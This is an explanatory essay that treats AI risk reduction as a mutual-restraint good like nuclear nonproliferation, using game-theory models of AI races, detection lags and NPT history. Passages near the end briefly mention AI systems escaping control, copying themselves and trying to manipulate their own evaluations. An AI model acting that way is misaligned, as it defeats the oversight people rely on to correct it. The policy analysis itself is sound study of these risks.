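# AI risk reduction as a mutual-restraint good, compared with nuclear nonproliferation

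## What a mutual-restraint good is

A mutual-restraint good is a benefit that everyone shares and that exists only while the parties able to take some action refrain from it. Nuclear nonproliferation is the standard example. Most countries are safer when few states have nuclear weapons, and that lasts only as long as the states that could build a bomb decide not to. The economist Scott Barrett set out the category in *Why Cooperate? The Incentive to Supply Global Public Goods* (2007), a book about why countries solve some shared problems and not others.

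Some proposals for artificial intelligence have the same form. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that leaders of rival American firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. As in arms control, one obstacle is that a firm that slows down may lose the lead to a firm that does not.

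### Public goods and Barrett's five types

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from enjoying it once it exists. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give examples of goods with only one of these properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A satellite network is non-rival, but its owner can exclude people. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest. A stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war have both properties.

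A country that spends nothing on protecting the climate gets the same climate as one that spends a great deal, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others, which economists call free riding. Within a country, the state can tax people and prosecute those who refuse to pay. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett points out that no institution above the state has such powers. International arrangements therefore have to be self-enforcing, which means each country must find it worthwhile to join and comply, given how the others will respond if it does not.

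The difficulty depends on the type of good. Barrett's book distinguishes five types, and notation helps describe three of them. Suppose n countries contribute the amounts q₁ to qₙ.

With a *single best effort* good, everyone gets whatever the largest contributor provides, max(q₁, …, qₙ). Deflecting an asteroid is the usual example, since one successful mission protects the whole planet. These goods are comparatively easy to supply, because any country that values the mission at more than it costs has reason to pay for all of it. If no single country values it that much, several can pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

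With a *weakest link* good, everyone gets the level set by the smallest contribution, min(q₁, …, qₙ). Smallpox, for example, could not be eradicated while it survived in any country, however thoroughly the others vaccinated. The smallpox campaign narrowly succeeded, but earlier campaigns against yellow fever and malaria failed.

With an *aggregate effort*, only the total, q₁ + … + qₙ, matters. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from. Each country has some reason to cut emissions on its own, because the first cuts are cheap, but it considers only its own benefit, so it cuts too little.

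*Coordination* goods require only that countries do the same thing. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents in cross-border traffic. No outside body has had to enforce the choice, because no country gains by differing from its neighbors.

That leaves *mutual restraint*, where supply depends on countries not doing something. Barrett's examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and bans on nuclear testing. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces the table in which Barrett compares the five types. Two of its rows matter especially to someone designing an agreement:

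| Type | Do countries need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Yes, if they supply the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination alone is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | No | Yes |
| Coordination | No | No, though enough countries must take part |

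### What is different about restraint

Barrett subtitled his book's chapter on mutual restraint "Agreeing What States Ought Not to Do". In such an agreement, each state holds back in exchange for the others holding back. Kaplow (2013) finds this exchange at the core of many international agreements, from weapons bans to promises not to adopt protectionist trade policies. Kaplow also notes that a state's willingness to comply may depend on whether the others comply, and that it often cannot be sure they do.

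The table has a "No" under cost sharing because nobody has to build anything. But those who refrain give up a possible gain, such as a weapon a state could have had or a market a company could have won. The value of that gain is hard to estimate because it depends on future events. Although most states have forsworn nuclear weapons, Herzog (2025) argues in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that doing so has disadvantages for every state, since no government can predict its security environment decades ahead.

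Forgone gains also differ from one party to the next, so the "No" in the table needs a qualification. There are no construction costs to divide, but some parties may still have to give others money or favors. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes proliferation as the product of many local rivalries in which both neighbors are tempted to arm, and shows how the superpowers could manage them with a mix of threats and bribes. Such bribes are also called side payments, meaning money, technology, access or a security promise given to a party in return for refraining. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives an example from outside the nuclear field. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, compensated developing countries for the extra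 cost of giving those chemicals up.

Successful restraint is harder to measure than a vaccination campaign, because nobody can count the bombs that governments chose not to build. From outside, a state that refrains looks the same as a state that hides its program well, so restraint agreements rely heavily on verification, the gathering of evidence that lets one party check whether another is keeping its commitment. Observers also cannot easily tell whether a state held back because of a treaty or never wanted the weapon. From the 1950s onward, forecasters expected many more nuclear-armed states than have appeared, but how much of the difference the treaty explains is disputed.

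Not everyone treats mutual restraint as a separate type of good. Bodansky's *What's in a Concept?* lists only aggregate effort, single best effort and weakest link. Barrett's 2006 chapter has the same three "technologies of supply" and covers mutual restraint under a separate heading, the prisoners' dilemma. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by breaking a deal whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone breaks it than if everyone keeps it. The chapter's example is the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which it also counts as an aggregate good.

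The two classifications are best read as describing different things, since max, min and sum describe how contributions combine and "restraint" describes what a contribution consists of. Contributions to a restraint good can therefore combine in more than one way, and a designer needs to know which applies. Nonproliferation can fail by degrees. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, compared with the five that the main treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and this has reduced the good without eliminating it. Other restraint goods may be closer to all or nothing.

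### Restraint and the weakest link

A restraint good differs from a weakest-link good, but the two are easy to confuse because a single party can spoil either one. In some cases the arithmetic is also identical. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster, which would hit both firms, depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety. Protection therefore depends on the minimum of the two firms' restraint, as it would for a weakest-link good.

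The difference lies in why a party fails. A country where polio persists would itself be better off without the disease, and probably fails to get rid of it because of too little money, too few clinics or a war. Anomaly's review of *Why Cooperate?* (2009) concludes that other countries have a selfish reason to help failed states develop, since those states can be the weak links. Such help does little for a restraint good and may do harm, because the party that breaks a promise of restraint is usually capable and expects to gain. Defection means taking the forbidden action, openly or secretly, while others refrain. More engineers and better laboratories would only make defection easier. Preventing it requires changing what the party stands to gain or lose by defecting.

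Restraint therefore differs from disease eradication in two practical ways. Eradication takes work in every country where the disease could survive, while restraint is needed only from the parties able to take the forbidden step, which may be a handful. Eradication can also be finished, as it was with smallpox, after which countries could stop vaccinating and save the money. Restraint has to continue indefinitely, and the temptation to abandon it may grow as the forbidden step gets cheaper.

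Barrett's table lists nonproliferation under mutual restraint but securing nuclear materials under weakest link. A badly guarded store of enriched uranium endangers everyone, yet its owner gains only a small saving from guarding it badly, and foreign money for fences and training can solve the problem. A government that is secretly enriching uranium for a bomb poses a different problem, which better security at its facilities would not solve.

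### The nuclear bargain in outline

Most of what follows draws on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which came into force in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of its nuclear activities.

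In return, the treaty recognizes those members' right to civilian nuclear technology and requires states to cooperate in its peaceful use if they are able. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. The UN Security Council made a looser security promise alongside the treaty in June 1968. It recognized that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would oblige it to act immediately, and it welcomed the intention of some members to assist the victim.

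The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance. Under its safeguards, governments declare the nuclear material they hold. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, seals and cameras to verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one.

About 190 states belong to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's terms restrain its members unequally, because five states had already built nuclear weapons before it was written and it forbids only the other members from doing so.

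### Where AI limits fit, and which safety work does not

Developers *train* a modern AI model by running it on enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to bring its output closer to what they want. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, on many thousands of specialized chips in data centers. A *frontier developer* is a company or state project, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest existing capability. A *compute cap* would ban training AI systems with more than a stated amount of compute. A *pause* would halt development beyond a stated level, for a time or until certain conditions hold. Many such proposals stem from a worry about *recursive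 self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Caps, pauses and pacing are mutual-restraint goods for the same reasons nonproliferation is. A developer contributes by not training a system it could train. It gives up profit or power, and it shares the benefit with rivals that may not have held back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that holds back alone falls behind and is still exposed to any risk the rival creates. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the same framing, defining cooperation as adhering to a safety or restraint protocol and defection as departing from it.

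Classifying AI risk reduction as a mutual-restraint good assumes that very advanced AI built without adequate safeguards threatens everyone, including people who had no part in building it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* states this assumption openly. Without it, a cap on AI development is merely a burden, or worse. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

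Anomaly's review makes a similar point against Barrett, who counted international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objects that few people have an informed opinion on either, and that a public good has to be something people actually want, rather than what a moral theory says they should want. The objection also applies to limits on AI, but it is weaker when the danger is narrow and well evidenced. It has least force against a limit on systems that could kill people everywhere, since hardly anyone wants that outcome, and much more against broad limits on useful systems whose dangers are speculative.

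Much other work on AI safety is a public good but doesn't require restraint. Published research is the clearest case. When someone publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use the method, and nobody has to give up building anything. Grace classes the technical problem of making advanced AI safe as a single best effort, like asteroid defense. She reserves mutual restraint for what governments would have to forgo, which is seizing the benefits of superintelligent AI for themselves and racing one another to get it. Single best effort seems right for one decisive discovery, but aggregate effort better describes safety knowledge that accumulates through many small results. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists from several countries attempted to direct both kinds of effort by sorting research problems into building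 trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks and controlling them after release. A common format for reporting test results would be a coordination good. Protecting trained models from theft looks like a weakest-link good, for the same reason that guarding uranium does.

Writers often group the underfunding of safety with cheating on safety agreements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists under collective action problems both actors who let others pay for safety and countries that sign safety agreements while secretly continuing development. More research funding would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for inspection and some consequence for cheating.

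In practice the categories also interfere with one another. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability entanglement" in which some safety measures advance AI capabilities as a by-product and others require advanced capabilities. A laboratory that publishes a technique for making models follow instructions more reliably adds to shared safety knowledge, but it may also give every competitor a more useful product and a reason to train its next model sooner.

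## Testing whether the parties gain from restraint

A restraint agreement has to be self-enforcing, so its designer has to work out what each party wants. A government that would gladly refrain if it trusted its rival needs reassurance. A government that would cheat if it could, but still prefers the deal to no deal, needs inspections backed by some threat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard games for these two cases and for two less promising ones.

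### Four games

Suppose two parties, either governments or frontier developers, decide each month whether to refrain from a dangerous step or to race. The table shows what one of them gets for the month. The numbers are illustrative.

| | The other refrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This party refrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **This party races** | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), but if both race, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models the nuclear arms race this way. A country loses 1 by building weapons, and takes 2 from its rival if it alone has them. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1.

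Changing the order of the four payoffs produces other games. If a lone racer got less than 3, each party would prefer to refrain as long as it was confident that the other would too. This is an *assurance game*, which some writers call a trust dilemma. In *chicken*, each party wants to race if the other refrains, but to refrain if the other races, because a race between both is the worst result for each. In *deadlock*, a party prefers to race whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so it would gain nothing from a treaty that only limits racing.

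It is hard to tell which game the parties are in. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complains that most of the work in this kind of analysis goes into arguing about what the right preferences are, and that the theory doesn't help settle that argument. The table still helps identify which disputed fact determines the game.

### How long a violation can stay hidden

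In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both parties race unless a third party enforces a deal between them. Barrett rules out such enforcement for countries in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. The parties can still enforce a deal themselves if they face each other month after month and each threatens to race permanently once it catches the other racing. Real agreements mostly rely on milder punishments, but this one makes the arithmetic simple.

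Let L be the *detection lag*, the time in months between the start of a violation and its discovery by the others. Let δ be the monthly *discount factor*, the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives a month from now. A party that keeps the deal gets 3 every month, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A party that breaks it gets 5 a month for L months and 1 a month ever after, which is worth

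(5 − 4δᴸ)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᴸ, that is, when

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.97, a payoff a year away is worth about 69% of the same payoff now, and the detection lag can be as long as 22 months. That limit seems easy to meet, since few governments could hide a large project for nearly two years.

The result is generous because it assumes the injured party can always catch up enough to pull the violator down to 1. With AI that may be false. Suppose each undetected month also carries a 5% chance that the violator gains a decisive lead, after which nobody can answer it and it keeps its 5 a month forever. The threat now works only if no such lead has appeared by the time of discovery, which has probability 0.95ᴸ. The condition becomes

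(0.95δ)ᴸ ≥ 1/2,

and the limit falls from 22 months to 8. If the monthly chance is 10% the limit is 5 months, and at 20% it is 2.

That chance is unlikely to stay constant. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulates a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in about the last three. Inspectors who need six months to find a hidden project might be quick enough at the start of such a period and far too slow at the end. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on restraint between countries, an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

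Fudenberg and Koh derive a similar limit from different assumptions. In one version of their model, a firm's rival sees its new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. Two firms that keep to the speed of safety research advance at a rate g, which is less than 1, while a firm that secretly races advances at a rate of 1. By the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and the rival can never close it because its own maximum rate is also 1. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if the lag is below some maximum.

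Monitoring also has to show each party promptly that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm finds out too late to reciprocate when its rival stops, so neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no party can improve on by changing only its own.) A verification system that is good at catching cheaters but slow to confirm compliance would not solve this problem.

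### When racing endangers everyone

So far racing has hurt only the party left behind. Now suppose that everyone loses d in any month when somebody races, where d is the chance that the month's racing causes a catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. If both parties show restraint, each still gets 3. A lone racer gets 5 − d, a lone restrainer gets −d, and if both race, each gets 1 − d.

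If its rival refrains, a party now gets 3 by refraining and 5 − d by racing, so racing is no longer better once d reaches 2. If its rival races, it gets −d by refraining and 1 − d by racing, so racing is still better by 1. A danger above 2 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found the same switch in a model from the research organization RAND (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). It occurs when the harm from AI acting against its developers' intentions exceeds the advantage of moving first, which in the table is 2, the difference between 5 and 3. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that adding accumulating existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

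A danger d below 2 still helps sustain restraint by letting the parties tolerate a longer lag. The condition on the lag becomes δᴸ ≥ (2 − d)/4. At d = 1 the parties can tolerate a lag of 45 months, compared with 22 at d = 0. With the 5% monthly chance of a decisive lead, they can tolerate 16 months instead of 8.

When d is above 2, whether a party should refrain depends on how confident it is that its rival will. If it thinks its rival will refrain with probability p, it does better to refrain when p ≥ 1/(d − 1). It has to be at least 50% confident when d = 3, but only 20% when d = 6. When d is barely above 2, it has to be almost certain. The amount of verification an assurance game needs therefore depends on how far d is above 2.

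The best-known argument that the AI race is an assurance game comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that under those assumptions racing is extremely dangerous:

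- A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the leader's data centers first, even at the risk of a wider war.
- A system able to defeat the world's militaries would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Progress fast enough to produce a decisive lead also leaves little time to learn how to control the result.
- The few people in charge of the system would have as decisive an advantage over their own country as over others, which democracy might not survive.

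In one model, each state gets 10 if both refrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it refrains alone. A state should then refrain if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so verification could be far from perfect. But that threshold is only as reliable as the 10, which was chosen to illustrate the argument.

The finance researcher David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all human cognitive work) in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins winner and loser alike. Because the loss from ruin appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Both may then deploy a system that each expects to do more harm than good, and this happens under a wider range of conditions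 as the catastrophe gets worse.

The table contains both results. Tan assumes that the rival will race, so his players are in the right-hand column, where d appears in both cells and cancels out of the comparison. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, when the left-hand column is still available. A greater danger makes restraint more attractive to a party that expects restraint from others, but not to one that expects a race. Governments that want an agreement should therefore put at least as much effort into showing their own restraint as into publicizing the danger. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters along the way won't slow the race. That seems too strong, because his model holds fixed what each side expects of the other, and a disaster that both witness could change those expectations.

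The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. The calculation above counts d once however many parties race. If each racer adds its own d, two racers get 1 − 2d each. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while d is below 1. Between 1 and 2 it becomes a game of chicken, because a party whose rival is racing would rather hold back than double the risk. Above 2, refraining is best whatever the other party does, so the parties don't need a treaty.

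Models of AI races differ on which firms add to the risk. In Gan's, every laboratory does, because a catastrophe can start at any of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leading firm's position counts, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up, and a leader can reduce the danger by itself. Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike firms that race. In their model, α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β measures how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain permanent joint restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these cutoffs, both racing and restraint are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs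 are 0.5 and 1.

Some of the dangers Katzke and Futerman list, such as an attack on the racer's data centers or a coup by those who control the system, fall more heavily on the racer than on others. Those harms don't cancel in the way Tan describes. Anyone designing a restraint agreement therefore needs to consider the source of the danger nearly as much as its size. A party has some reason to hold back even when others don't if each extra racer adds to the risk, but if one reckless developer can impose the full risk on everyone, the agreement has to provide assurance about every capable party.

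### Rivalry, information and who is ahead

The table leaves out how bitterly the parties compete, what they know about each other and which of them leads. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest formal AI race model, covers the first two. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

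If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. More teams or more enmity raises the probability, and a larger μ lowers it.

They found, surprisingly, that information can be harmful. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either's capability, and 67% if each knows its own, whether or not it also knows its rival's. At half the enmity, the risk is zero with no information, 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, later found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky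 than private knowledge. Rivals who discover that they are far apart may compete less, while those who discover that they are close may drastically cut safety to win.

This is not an argument against inspection. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot stay out of the race, so they learn how strong a rival is but never whether it is keeping a promise. The model does suggest that, at least when the rivalry is bitter, inspectors should confirm that a party is below a limit without revealing exactly how capable it is.

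*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states and is always worse than losing. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A cap that only the leader accepts could therefore raise the shared risk by letting a determined rival get close enough to try to win by cutting corners.

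In the same model, safety research that makes a powerful version of AI somewhat safer may increase overall risk, because it can lead states to deploy that version when they would otherwise have settled for a weaker one. Large enough safety improvements do reduce risk.

States at different positions in a race may have different incentives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between pausing and racing for ASI, which they assume carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about who can build ASI at all. Both states race when the harm is small and they are near parity, and both pause when the harm is very large. Between these extremes, the model can produce an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does,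 or "subversion", in which the frontrunner prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Reassurance would not persuade that laggard to pause, so it needs a penalty or a reward. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study one such reward, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race.

It also helps to know why the parties race. Gan separates two motives: they want to win the commercial prize, and they ignore the part of the hazard that falls on others. In his illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the motives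 can be removed. Its share is 44% if the starting risk is 25%. A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for the same reason. In that accord, six leading AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

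These figures come from assumptions about compute, learning and risk, several of which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The assumption that safety research continues during a delay deserves special attention in any negotiation, because it is the reason delay helps in the model. The payoff of 3 for mutual restraint therefore depends on someone using the delay to make progress on safety. If the danger came only from having AI systems in use, at the same rate whatever their capability, slowing down would prolong the exposure and raise the risk.

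### Why caring about the future cuts both ways

A discount factor close to 1 makes violations less tempting, because the violator cares more about future punishment. Many theorists of cooperation concluded that the longer the parties expect to deal with each other, the better the prospects for agreement. Fearon objects that the parties have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. Usually they would all prefer any of several agreements to none, but they rank those agreements differently. For example, a compute cap set at the size of the largest existing training run suits whoever has already trained a model that big. Parties that expect to live with the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for favorable ones.

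The numbers in the table show both effects. Suppose the parties race while they negotiate, getting 1 a month each, and one believes that holding out can raise its payoff under the deal from 3 to 3.5. It would accept up to 7 months of delay for this at δ = 0.97, and up to 22 months at δ = 0.99. The same change in δ raises the tolerable detection lag from 22 months to 68. The higher δ therefore makes the deal much easier to keep but much slower to reach. Fearon suggests that such hard bargaining may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the difficulty of enforcement does.

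A shared danger makes delay more harmful. With d = 3, the party in the example would hold out for at most 3 months at δ = 0.97. But that assumes it believes in the danger, or at least can't gain by appearing not to. Fearon notes that each side usually has private information about the worst terms it would accept, which allows it to bluff. A government that is privately alarmed about AI may get a better offer by appearing unconcerned.

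### When the parties disagree about the danger

Everything above assumes that d is the same for both parties, which is the weakest premise in the case for treating AI restraint as an assurance game. Nobody can measure d, because it is a guess about an event that has not happened, and as Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the risk they perceive. Even informed people disagree widely about that risk. In the surveys they cite, which cover more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% see at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

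Parties also disagree about the benefits of racing. Let b be what a party thinks it gains each month from its own racing, through sales, medical advances or military uses, whether or not the others race. This adds b to both cells in the racing row, so the game now depends on b − d. The party is in an assurance game if b − d is below −2, a prisoner's dilemma if it is between −2 and 2, and a deadlock if it is above 2.

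Suppose two governments both put b at 1, but one puts d at 4 and the other at 0. The worried government would keep an agreement as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The unworried one is in a prisoner's dilemma and would keep the agreement only if the detection lag satisfied δᴸ ≥ 3/4. That allows a lag of at most 9 months at δ = 0.97, or 3 months if there is also a 5% monthly chance of a decisive lead. A designer therefore has to set the detection standard for the least worried party that could break the agreement. A limit based on the parties' average fear, or on the designer's own, would be too loose.

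Many people think the major powers are in a deadlock, with b − d well above 2, and cite both military and commercial ambitions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire artificial general intelligence. Shortly after an open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward it backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this as evidence that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Some people who see a deadlock doubt the danger altogether, while others accept it and would race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival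 seemed unacceptable.

That last position may not be a deadlock. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. Racing is therefore the rational choice. But the 20% is a belief about what China will do, and an agreement with credible inspection could bring it below 10%. A party that says it must race because its rival will is describing the right-hand column of the table, where the rival races. The test is whether it would still race if it were sure the rival had stopped, and few advocates of racing answer that directly.

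*Against Racing to AGI* disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, by much more than its supporters allow, and that winning may not bring complete domination over the losers. Both points lower b − d. The points are independent, so a reader who finds the catastrophe far-fetched could still accept that winning is worth less than supporters claim.

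The strength of these replies depends on whom they address. Katzke and Futerman have a good answer to anyone who wants ASI for a decisive military advantage, since anyone who expects ASI to be that powerful should also expect it to be dangerous. They have much less to say to a government that wants steady commercial and military gains from ordinary AI. They acknowledge this, describing the dominant American goal as a general technological lead and arguing that it need not include a race to ASI. For broad limits on AI, deadlock seems to describe at least some capable parties better than an assurance game does. The case for an assurance game is much better for a narrow limit on systems that could escape control, because b is smaller and d is larger.

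A company and its government may also differ in whether they gain from restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Firms may therefore be in a deadlock with one another while their governments are not, and a government could then impose limits that its companies would not agree to among themselves.

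Roussel and colleagues think the gap in perceptions is closing. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence is modest, because American public opinion is at most one influence on Washington and does not show how officials in Beijing rate the risk.

Governments might not need to agree on d in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they only need to agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic for both, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself, and on the warning signs that should trigger a slowdown. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations. A government that thinks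 the danger is remote gives up little by signing, because it expects never to have to slow down. However, the signs would have to appear early enough to act on, and a government close to winning at that point would have the most to lose by stopping.

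## Judging how well nonproliferation has worked and how far it carries over

Game theory can show that restraint is possible, but not that governments will sustain it for decades. The best evidence on whether they will comes from nuclear weapons, since most countries able to build them don't have them. This record's value as a precedent for AI depends on how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to that restraint, and whether the causes of that restraint would also operate with AI.

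### Counting nuclear states and abandoned programs

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Only five more countries have the bomb today (China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), although dozens have the money, scientists and technology to build one (Bressler 2021, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Center for Strategic and International Studies).

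Kennedy's warning is a poor basis for judging the NPT, though. He was defending talks whose result would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so he had reason to stress the danger. One of his earlier forecasts had also proved too high. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as citing signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the presidential term in 1964. Only five countries had tested a weapon by then, and the NPT was still four years away. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter (2010) finds the same weakness in later predictions of a cascade of new nuclear states. He finds that many of these predictions rest on assumptions that draw little on research into why countries gave up the bomb. A forecast based on how many countries could build a bomb will be too high if most of them don't want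 one.

The countries that showed some interest are a more informative starting point. Bleek (2017) reviewed the historical record country by country in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* About 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 launched one, and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. The 10 include South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. So 14 countries explored a program and went no further, while 7 launched one without getting a deliverable weapon. The totals are approximate, because governments hide such programs and historians disagree about when an inquiry becomes a program. A second summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programs.

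On these figures, most of the restraint happened early. More than half of the countries that launched a program acquired the bomb, compared with about a third of those that explored one. If AI projects behave similarly, an agreement is most likely to work with parties that have not yet committed money and prestige to the step it forbids.

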